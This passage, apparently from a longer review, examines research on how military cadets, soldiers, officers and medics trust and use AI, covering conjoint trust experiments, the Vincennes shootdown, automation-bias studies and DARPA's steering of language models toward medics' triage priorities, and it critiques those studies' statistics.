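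The cadets' priorities were nearly the reverse of the philosophers'. Sparrow considers a weapon unacceptable if nobody can be held responsible for what it does, even if it is accurate. The cadets cared more about whether it would hit the right target and stay under control. Galliott and Wyatt suggest they worried more about a robot going rogue than about military accountability, which officers have to consider anyway. Perhaps the cadets also assumed that someone would always be accountable, as someone is for everything else in an army, though the responsibility gap is a reason to doubt this.

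Between 83 and 89 percent of cadets said an important benefit was reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12 percent said the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants. Only 26.5 percent considered lower cost important, though defence planners often cite it as a reason to automate.

The low figure for enemy combatants troubled Galliott and Wyatt, who recommend more ethics training. But injuring enemy combatants is part of what soldiers lawfully do, and a cadet can accept this while respecting an enemy who surrenders, so the figure is less worrying than it looks. It does suggest that the argument from dignity, which protects enemy soldiers too, would not be the most persuasive with this audience.

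### What cadets and soldiers want to know about the machine

In an article about design, Galliott and Wyatt report that opaque or unreliable decision-making would be a bigger barrier for the next generation of officers than difficulty of use. These officers also need to be able to monitor the systems nominally under their command. The researchers asked about several aids: a way to find out who authorised a robot's actions, a description of what it plans to do, its confidence in its decisions, the level of risk it will assume in targeting, and confirmation that it has understood an instruction.

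Most of these resemble what a good officer expects from a subordinate. A lieutenant who sends a sergeant to clear a building wants to hear the order repeated back and the plan explained, while a pleasant manner is welcome but not essential. The preference also fits Miller's account of delegation, in which the supervisor has to know what the subordinate can and can't do.

American soldiers have made similar demands. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes from the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons. The researchers questioned soldiers, mostly American, after field exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. Eighty-eight of the soldiers completed a questionnaire of 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons.

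Some of the soldiers said they would never use an AI weapon, others would use one if a person supervised, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let an AI identify, target and engage by itself. They were generally more comfortable with AI for non-lethal tasks such as surveillance and detecting or identifying targets. They expected AI to make units more lethal and reduce their workload, but didn't regard it as a teammate or a substitute for a human fighter.

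Many of their worries, such as battery life, weather, ruggedness and lost connections, would apply to any army equipment. For autonomous weapons they added three requirements. The weapon must distinguish targets from non-targets, it must show its status and how it reached its conclusions, and commanders and operators must be able to control it throughout an attack, including with an emergency stop. Soldiers also asked for the weapon's record of successes and failures in similar missions, and wanted to try it themselves in difficult conditions.

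In the open answers, soldiers asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some demanded 100 percent for friendly forces and civilians. These answers are hard to reconcile with a separate questionnaire, in which 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they would act on its report about a person, a robot or a vehicle. The averages were only 70 to 80 percent. If a system's confidence is well calibrated, a quarter of the reports it makes at 75 percent confidence will be wrong.

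The two standards may refer to different actions, since the 22 soldiers were thinking about several phases of an attack, and pointing a camera at a suspicious vehicle requires less certainty than firing at it. Mezzacappa and colleagues also urge caution because so few people answered. The 75 percent figure therefore does not justify building a weapon that fires at that level.

### How a conjoint experiment works

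In October 2023, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army War College and the US Naval War College, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). The services draw future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. He didn't simply ask officers whether they trust autonomous weapons, because one may think of a ship's missile defences and another of a drone hunting people in a city. The conjoint method avoids this problem.

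In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge whole packages of features that a computer puts together at random. Lushenko's officers imagined a large war against a peer adversary, in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. He varied nine features:

- platform (ground, air or space)
- purpose
- precision
- autonomy
- civilian casualties
- friendly soldiers saved
- contribution to the mission
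- regulation
- which other country had adopted the technology

Each officer rated nine such packages from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko then converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale, where 0.5 is neutral.

The statistic he relies on is the average marginal component effect. It measures how much the average rating changes when one feature switches from a baseline to another value, averaged over all the combinations of the other features. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that only purpose and autonomy vary, and that officers give these average ratings:

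| Purpose | Person and machine share control | Fully autonomous | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | .75 | .70 | −.05 |
| Strike | .65 | .50 | −.15 |
| Average | .70 | .60 | −.10 |

The average marginal component effect of full autonomy is −.10, the average of the two changes. The .70 and .60 in the bottom row are marginal means, the average trust in all systems with each degree of autonomy, whatever their purpose. No officer has to rate every combination. The features are assigned at random, so with enough ratings the autonomous systems and the others will differ on average only in autonomy.

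Autonomy reduces trust three times as much for a strike as for intelligence collection, a difference that the average of −.10 does not show.

### What changed American officers' trust

These are some of Lushenko's actual results:

| Feature | Mean trust | Effect compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | .68 | +.07 compared with strikes |
| Protection | .66 | +.05 compared with strikes |
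| Maximum precision | .70 | +.11 compared with moderate precision |
| Moderate precision | .59 | Baseline |
| Shared control | .68 | Baseline |
| Full autonomy | .59 | −.09 compared with shared control |
| Highest civilian casualties | .47 | −.31 compared with 0 to 2 casualties |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | +.05 compared with medium |
| International regulation | .67 | +.09 compared with no regulation |

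Full autonomy lowered trust by .09, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Lushenko puts the reduction at .12 when the purpose was a strike. Officers also trusted manually controlled systems less than systems in which a person and the machine shared control. They apparently wanted the machine to do some of the work and a person to be able to direct it. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

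Average trust in fully autonomous systems was .59, above the neutral point of .5. Autonomy alone was therefore not enough to turn the average officer against a technology. But this average includes systems that only collect intelligence or relay messages, so it doesn't show that officers trust autonomous weapons. In the table, only the average for the highest civilian casualties fell below .5.

That drop of .31 is by far the largest effect, and it counts against the idea that officers care only about winning. But the size of an effect in a conjoint experiment depends on how far apart the researcher sets the values. One officer referred to a system that causes one to two thousand civilian casualties and saves at most two soldiers. The step from almost no civilian casualties to mass casualties is much bigger than the step from moderate to maximum precision, so the results don't show that officers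 care three times as much about civilians as about accuracy.

The same officer would accept civilian casualties if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers". The law of proportionality sets no such ratio between civilian deaths and soldiers saved. Setting an AI system's limits by asking officers what they would trust could therefore produce limits that the law does not recognise.

Lushenko emphasises international regulation, which raised trust by .09 compared with no regulation. But mean trust under American regulation was almost identical, at .66, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that officers want some outside rules. Some officers said they preferred international oversight because it would ensure compliance with international law.

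The American officers' trust in the technology did not differ meaningfully by whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted it. In the Finnish answers of 2025, the adversary was the main argument for using more AI, but the Finns were explaining why they would not restrict AI, rather than rating their trust in it. China's having a system is a reason to want the same one, but it is not evidence that the system works. Some of the Americans trusted a system less if China had it, because China might then know how to defeat it.

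The sample was small and not representative of the American military. Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings in an account of what appears to be the same experiment, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. When officers saw the same package twice, their answers matched 87 percent of the time, so they were probably not clicking at random.

He repeated the experiment in November 2023 with almost 500 university students training to become American officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. In contrast, the Australian cadets ranked accuracy as the most important risk. People may call accuracy important when asked about it separately, but accept less of it when they have to weigh it against mission success.

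### A battlefield technology or a strategic adviser?

Lushenko presents his results as evidence about trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", such as deliberations about escalating a crisis. But the scenario his officers read opens with a new technology that the army uses in a war already under way, and several of the technology's features make sense only for equipment in the field. A program that advises a president on whether to blockade a port has no ground, air or space version. Its precision would also be hard to define, because there are not thousands of similar blockades over which to count false positives.

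In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko describes trust in working with AI "on the battlefield", which is much closer to the scenarios the officers read. In the 2026 paper, he defends the wider interpretation by arguing that senior officers probably judge AI by similar factors at every level of war, because their job is to connect tactics to strategy. He invites researchers who disagree to write new scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

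Lushenko's earlier work is a reason to accept that invitation. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same two colleges, in which officers' trust depended on whether AI made tactical or strategic decisions and on who oversaw it. We therefore can't assume that results about one level of decision apply to the other.

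As further support, Lushenko's 2026 paper cites research on senior British officers, which he says found a largely similar set of factors behind their attitudes to AI. But the study he cites, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental abilities beyond the normal range. Miron and colleagues ran nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about nine ethical principles, including informed consent, privacy and human dignity. Informed consent matters when an army wants to alter a soldier's body, but views on it are weak evidence of whether a British colonel would let software choose a target or draft a campaign plan.

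There is still little research on military attitudes to AI. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) draws on a survey of Australian academy cadets but describes data on how algorithmic combat affects military personnel as limited. Lushenko's conjoint experiment is useful evidence about equipment for a major war, while his 2023 experiment is the better guide on strategic advice.

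### Approving a technology without trusting it

In that experiment, four groups of officers read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a baseline version that specified neither. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

Officers seem more willing to let AI help plan a war than to give it control. They were most negative about strategic decisions under machine oversight, for which trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group and support was 18.3 percent lower. When humans oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 percent lower than in the baseline group.

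Oddly, the American officers supported using AI for tactical decisions under machine oversight more than they supported the other three uses, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this use "minotaur warfare", after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs and people carry out its decisions. It could mean an AI controlling patrols of soldiers, which resembles the task that many Finnish officers refused.

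An officer can rationally support using a system they distrust. They may doubt that it will perform as promised but still want it because they expect to lose without it to an enemy who finds and strikes targets faster. Lushenko thinks this expectation of speed explains the support, and that officers may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they would not prefer. The Finnish comments of 2025 reflect the same pressure, although Turunen and Keinonen did not measure trust and support separately.

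Once the armed forces have bought a system, officers who distrust it may intervene so often that the promised speed is lost. Galliott and Wyatt describe another likely outcome, in which a platoon commander's distrust spreads to the soldiers and the unit leaves the robot behind, regardless of doctrine. Officers may also use a system they doubt because their superiors expect results, and then have to answer for decisions they never believed in.

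So a survey that asks officers only whether they approve of military AI can make them look more comfortable with it than they are. The table below sorts the tasks by the most common type of answer. "Refused" means that refusal or distrust was more common than acceptance among those who discussed the task. In most rows, some respondents disagreed with the more common view.

| Task | Answer | Who said so, and on what terms |
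|---|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence, surveillance | Accepted | Lushenko's officers gave intelligence collection a mean trust of .68; the soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues were more comfortable with non-lethal tasks |
| Planning, and modelling options and risks | Accepted | Finnish officers, with a person making the decision |
| Producing the operational picture | Accepted on conditions | Finnish officers, if the system is well tested and understandable; many wanted a person to interpret the picture |
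| Identifying targets for an attack | Accepted on conditions | American soldiers, who asked for at least 90 percent accuracy and control throughout the attack |
| Using force in a predefined area without direct oversight | Accepted by a slim majority | 51.7 percent of the cadets in Galliott and Wyatt were at least somewhat willing to deploy with such a robot |
| Giving orders to soldiers | Refused where lives are at stake | Finnish officers; some would allow it when there is practically no alternative action |
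| Setting its own tasks and using force anywhere | Refused | About 47 percent of the Australian cadets were unwilling to deploy with such a robot, and 13.2 percent were fully willing |
| Making the final decision to kill | Refused | Many Finnish officers and some American ones; a few American soldiers would allow it |
| Making strategic decisions under machine oversight | Refused | The American officers in Lushenko's 2023 experiment trusted and supported this use least |

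## How cadets use AI advice when identifying targets

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian speedboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at what its crew took for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The missiles hit Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed nearly 300 people. The Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, an air-defence system that combines radar, displays and missiles. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the disaster to illustrate algorithm aversion. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own wrong judgment. The claim comes from CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which Kahn co-wrote.

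In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could recognise the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to make that judgment, and the first label on the airliner was "unidentified assumed hostile".

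*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, describes the crew's errors. An operator picked up a military transponder signal, probably from an F-14 on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner taking off. Later the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet far away. The captain was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet, but the ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

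The crew had accurate data but misread it or attached it to the wrong aircraft, so they had no correct identification to reject. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the accident to a much earlier stage, when the navy and its contractors decided what the software should do with only weak ties to the sailors who would use it. The chairman's recommendations are consistent with this, since he wanted the navy to consider showing on the main display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

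The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, may have been the only person who wrongly trusted a machine that day. He correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, but assumed that the Vincennes had better information and kept his assessment to himself.

The US Army had the opposite problem with Patriot, a missile-defence system much like Aegis. According to CSET, army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training relied on rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot twice misclassified US-led coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system could not fire by itself, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

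After an accident, it is hard to tell whether people trusted a machine too much, trusted it too little, or misread the screen. An experiment makes this easier because the researchers know what the machine advised, whether the advice was right, and what the person thought before seeing it.

### The aircraft task at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran such an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from the nine-country sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

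Either group could plausibly have done worse. Officers might rely on AI more than civilians do because they have to decide quickly, know their own limits, and rarely understand the technology. But cadets train for decisions with serious consequences, and West Point teaches all of them something about AI.

Participants first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each whether they were right. They then completed ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

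Suppose a cadet looks at a picture of an aircraft and answers "enemy". The cadet then reads that an AI has identified the aircraft as friendly and has "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions. After being reminded of the first answer, the cadet gives a final one. The researchers recorded whether cadets switched answers.

The adviser could be an AI or a human analyst, well tested or still in testing, and right or wrong. A computer assigned these eight conditions at random. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to change their answer.

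Kahn and colleagues then sorted the easier rounds in which cadets had an AI adviser into four groups by outcome. They left out the harder rounds because a crucial feature was hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice by looking.

| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Participant switched to the AI's answer | Automation bias | Correct use |
| Participant did not switch | Correct rejection | Algorithm aversion |

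### How often people followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Both figures understate the chance that bad advice misleads someone.

The 3.9 percent is 20 cases out of 516. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in 44 percent of rounds, one would expect about 519 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 516 therefore seems to include the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could follow wrong advice. The civilian total of 1,592 fits the same pattern. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, halving the totals gives a better idea of the risk:

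| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | About 8% | About 18% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| As a share of rounds with correct advice | About 89% | About 90% |

A statistical model in the same paper, which uses only the rounds with wrong advice, gives nearly the same result for automation bias. It estimates that wrong advice persuaded cadets 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent of the time (15.0 to 21.3).

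Even these rates understate how easily people give up a right answer, because sometimes the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the AI's, so they had no right answer to give up.

### How often people rejected correct advice

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. If 229 is the number of cadets who rejected correct advice, they rejected it about 89 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who mostly like AI. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, even cadets who had not rejected the advice because their first answer, such as "enemy", already matched it.

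The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, they received correct advice that differed from their own answer only about 60 times, and they switched in about 29 of those cases. By this rough estimate, cadets rejected correct advice about half the time when it could have helped them.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI advice, and that in both groups aversion was far more common than automation bias. Both conclusions are unreliable if the count includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, so correct advice should have contradicted them more often than it contradicted the cadets. Yet they switched to it in about the same share of rounds. Despite the similar percentages, cadets may therefore have been better than civilians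 at accepting good advice as well as at refusing bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

It is also doubtful that refusing this AI's advice was a mistake. The AI was right half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. A cadet who ignored its advice completely would have scored higher than one who always followed it. The participants did not know this, and some had just read that the AI was thoroughly tested.

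### Trust in a well-tested adviser

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. They switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5 percent) as for a human one (6.1 percent). Neither difference had much effect on the civilians. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper also gives overall switching rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians. But both descriptions appeared equally often, so the comparison between them should hold.

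Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. It is sensible to listen more to an adviser with a good record, and the soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues' survey asked to see such a record. But calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants, and in this experiment the "well-tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The cadets took claims about testing seriously but had no way to check them, and an officer who receives new software from a supplier may be in the same position.

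The cadets' attitudes fit their behaviour better. They were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians were and less likely to call it sinister, but they worried more about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans by a margin of 6.9 points, while the civilians agreed by a margin of 26.6 points.

### Did training make the difference?

The study did not test whether training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The researchers compared two groups that differ in many ways. They did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Training is the obvious explanation, and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) adopts it in its headline.

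One difference is that the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is true, but the experiment measured how people treat an AI's advice, and a few years of using chatbots could change that without any military training.

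Cadets and civilians also differed in skill at the task. A score of 52 percent on a choice between two answers is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by adopting the AI's answer. Automation bias requires, by definition, that the person could have noticed the error, and many civilians may not have been able to. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

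The same model also weakens the case for AI education. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on a short test of AI knowledge, but neither trust in AI nor overall AI background, which includes this score, predicted who followed wrong advice. Something other than AI knowledge seems to have made the cadets less likely to follow it. The cause might be general military training, West Point's selection of students, or the course credit cadets earned, which perhaps made them try harder.

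A randomised trial would settle much of this. Half of a class could take the AI course before the aircraft task and the other half afterwards. Until then, the result shows only that one group of future officers resisted bad advice fairly well. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Older officers would not necessarily do better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission, failing to act because the automation gave no warning. The West Point experiment could not detect such errors because participants who received no advice had no opportunity to reconsider. In a targeting cell, an error of omission might mean missing a school near the target because the software did not flag it.

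### Shoot or hold fire

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested how trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy decide whether to fire at a person. Vision AI is software that detects and labels objects in a video. The researchers made their own labels to imitate those of Athena AI, a commercial targeting aid.

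Each participant played a gunner who used a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The orders allowed fire only after "positive identification of hostile intent". In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared near the soldiers and took out an object. The participant could aim and shoot with a mouse or let the clip end.

In one series of clips, the stranger held a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothing. In the other, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Each participant saw twelve clips, each with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. A decision counted as correct if the participant shot someone with a weapon or spared someone with a camera or phone.

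The first round, in August 2024, had 54 participants. The labels made no difference, and the researchers suspected that the pictures were so clear that nobody needed help. In September they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 other participants. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent. The change of participants may explain some of that drop, since nearly half of the second group were second-years and the first group had none.

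The labels still had no statistically significant effect. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these percentages as results for the camera-and-rifle series, but their averages match the totals for both series combined. In blurred video, participants did best when the labels were wrong, probably by chance.

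### Who got shot

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants tended to hesitate before firing. By their interpretation, participants watching clear video decided correctly 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 percent when they should have shot.

This cannot be right if about half the clips showed a weapon, as the design implies, because the two figures would then average 82.5 percent, well above the reported total of 77.6 percent. The figures match that total only if they are grouped by what participants did, as the chart's caption describes them. On that reading, 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire and 68.9 percent of decisions to shoot were correct.

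Participants shot unarmed people far more often than they held fire on armed ones. Out of every 100 clear clips, they fired in about 68, shooting 47 armed people and 21 unarmed ones. Of the 32 clips in which they held fire, only about one showed an armed person. They therefore shot roughly 41 percent of the unarmed people in clear clips and, by the same calculation, about 52 percent of those in blurred video.

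The paper's statistical model supports this reading. For someone in military clothing with a rifle and a wrong label, it estimates a 93.7 percent chance of a correct decision in clear video. If the person holds a camera instead, the chance drops to 32.1 percent, so participants would shoot about two out of three such people. In blurred video they would shoot four out of five. The researchers deliberately chose an oddly shaped camera because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war. Participants did much better when the person held the phone.

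Vision AI is supposed to prevent errors like these. If participants had followed a correct label, they could have spared many of the people with cameras. Participants were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and more confident when the video was blurred than when it was clear.

### Why the labels may matter after all

Chance could easily produce a result that is not statistically significant, but such a result does not show that the true effect is zero, especially in a small sample. In the blurred camera-and-rifle series, 27 people made six decisions each, for a total of 162, or about 54 for each kind of label. They got about half right. At that accuracy, two groups of 54 decisions would have to differ by nearly 20 percentage points before the usual tests ruled out chance. This experiment would probably have missed the effect of a label that prevented one wrongful shooting in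 ten, which would be very valuable to an army.

When blurred video showed a person in uniform with a rifle, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87.3 percent with a wrong label and 69.6 percent with no label. Even this gap of almost 18 points was not statistically significant. The gap is probably noise, since it is hard to see why a wrong label would help, but an experiment this noisy could also miss a real effect.

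The model estimates one effect of labels for each series, across all the objects in it. Participants shot nearly everyone who had a weapon, so a correct label could hardly improve those decisions. If labels helped only when the stranger held a camera, including the rifle clips in the average would make the benefit look smaller.

The set-up also gave participants good reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same data, that the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Some found the clips too slow to create any urgency, and having 20 seconds to look reduced the need for help.

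An operator who has used a reliable system for months may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people make more errors of automation bias when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The advice at West Point and the labels in Australia were very often wrong, so both experiments may underestimate how much people would rely on a good system. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, with random errors. That would be closer to real use, but a system that is right 99 percent of the time may be the most dangerous.

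Their paper nevertheless concludes that some of the ethical worry about vision AI is unwarranted or at least premature, and that some of the optimism may be unfounded. The conclusion about optimism is easier to accept, because participants had correct labels available and still shot unarmed people. The conclusion about ethical worry goes too far, since labels seemed to influence moral decisions in an earlier pilot by the same group, and Dobos and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that these tools will have no effect in real battles.

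### Responsibility for a decision the AI advised

Both Australian papers also raise the possibility of a moral buffer between the operator and the act. If a gunner expects to share the blame with the software, he may check less carefully before firing. The experiment did not test this, because no lives were at stake and the researchers asked participants whether they had made the right decision, not how responsible they felt. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose telling future participants more about the consequences of a mistake, to see whether higher stakes make them rely on the AI or shift blame onto it.

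Participants in the experiment also reported how they thought the labels had affected them. In clear video, 51.8 percent of the answers about correct labels were that the label had no effect. In blurred video, the most common answers were that correct labels helped (37.7 percent) and that wrong labels did harm (45.2 percent).

So participants often felt an influence that the statistics did not detect. They may have been right, since the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect. Or they may have credited or blamed the label for a decision they would have made anyway. In an inquiry into a wrongful shooting, a gunner who killed someone holding a camera could sincerely testify that the label misled him, and an investigator could not easily tell whether it had.

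## When medics let an AI make triage decisions

Researchers could mark the West Point cadets right or wrong because every aircraft was either friendly or hostile. Medics in war often face decisions with no clear right answer. In triage, they choose which casualties to treat first when they lack the people or supplies to treat everyone at once, and two experienced medics may prioritize the same wounded soldiers differently. When experts disagree, an army can't judge an AI system simply by counting its mistakes.

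The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme, In the Moment, to find out what else might make people willing to delegate such decisions. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), a decision is difficult when experts would choose differently, nobody can say which choice is right, and the person deciding is short of time, unsure of the facts and torn between values. The programme's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to a system that shares their priorities. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Matt Turek, who managed the programme at the time, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. He looks for its causes in human characteristics such as risk tolerance and values rather than in error rates.

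Other triage research can still use error rates. In a separate competition, DARPA had teams look for physiological signs that a casualty will need a life-saving intervention, and such a prediction is either right or wrong.

Turek expected In the Moment to support both fully automated decisions and partly automated ones that people could override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). The software company Kitware, which builds AI decision-makers for the programme, describes the second phase, which began in April 2025, as "human-off-the-loop delegation" in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

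### Turning a medic's priorities into numbers

The researchers begin by measuring a medic's "decision-maker attributes", which are fairly stable tendencies that influence hard choices. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define four:

- merit focus: how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
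- affiliation focus: how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit
- personal safety: how far a medic puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous
- search or stay: how far a medic goes looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found

Researchers measure such tendencies by giving the medic short scenarios that force a choice. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for two other attributes: saving as many lives as possible and favouring patients likely to function well after treatment. In one scenario, a participant plays a combat medic with two casualties and picks one of five courses of action.

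Someone who usually tries to save the most lives will sometimes do otherwise, so Cohn and colleagues record the spread of a person's answers as well as the average. Single numbers had worked badly in an early test, where even AI decisions that the researchers wrote to match a target perfectly typically got a match score of only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1.

Cohn and colleagues estimated that accurately measuring the spread of a medic's answers takes 30 to 50 scenario questions, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and cut each scenario to six in the next. They filled the gaps with kernel density estimation, which draws a small hump around each observed answer and adds the humps together into a smooth curve. The curve contains no more information about the medic than those few answers, even though it looks complete.

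The attributes seem to reflect more than how medics answer a form. McVay and colleagues report that medics' scores predicted their later behavior in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

### Steering a language model towards a profile

The next step is to make an AI system decide as that medic would, and the simplest way is to instruct it in a prompt. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios with answers that express a high or low level of some attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion. They then gave language models a prompt that defined the attribute and described how a person high or low in it behaves.

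Without such a prompt, a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 chose the "high" answers about half the time. Hu and colleagues ran the model five times with the desired prompt and five times with its opposite, and counted the answers to the opposite prompt as votes against those answers. With this method, the model matched a high target in 83.0 percent of cases and a low target in 86.4 percent. The method did not work on every model, and Falcon 7B hardly improved.

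A later method takes the final choice away from the language model. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and a simple formula then picks the option closest to the target profile. Adams and colleagues tested it on moral questions and chatbot replies, but Kitware says it used the same approach for military triage.

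Suppose two soldiers have equally serious leg wounds after a vehicle crash, and only one medic is there. Casualty A belongs to the medic's own unit and caused the crash by driving recklessly. Casualty B was a passenger from another unit. All the numbers here are illustrative. A medic named Jones has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.3, while a medic named Patel has 0.2 and 0.9. The language model gives the two options these scores:

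| Option | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from Jones | Distance from Patel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | **0.10** |
| Treat B first | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.14** | 0.99 |

The distance is the length of a straight line between two points on a graph. For Jones and casualty B, it is √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.2 − 0.3)²) = 0.14. The system therefore treats B first when steered towards Jones and A first when steered towards Patel.

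This calculation does not include how serious the wounds are. That makes no difference while they are equally serious, but if B started to bleed faster, the choice would change only if the designers had made medical urgency one of the attributes or added a separate rule for it.

Steering may also work better in one direction than the other. In *DecisionFlow* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported frequent alignment errors in the 62 scenarios, corrected them and expanded the set to 200. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched high targets 88 percent of the time and low targets only 22 percent. Their method, which has the model lay out the options and relevant facts before deciding, raised these figures to 90.5 and 68 percent. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the imbalance shows how a system meant to imitate a particular medic can keep reverting to its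 own defaults.

### Scoring the match

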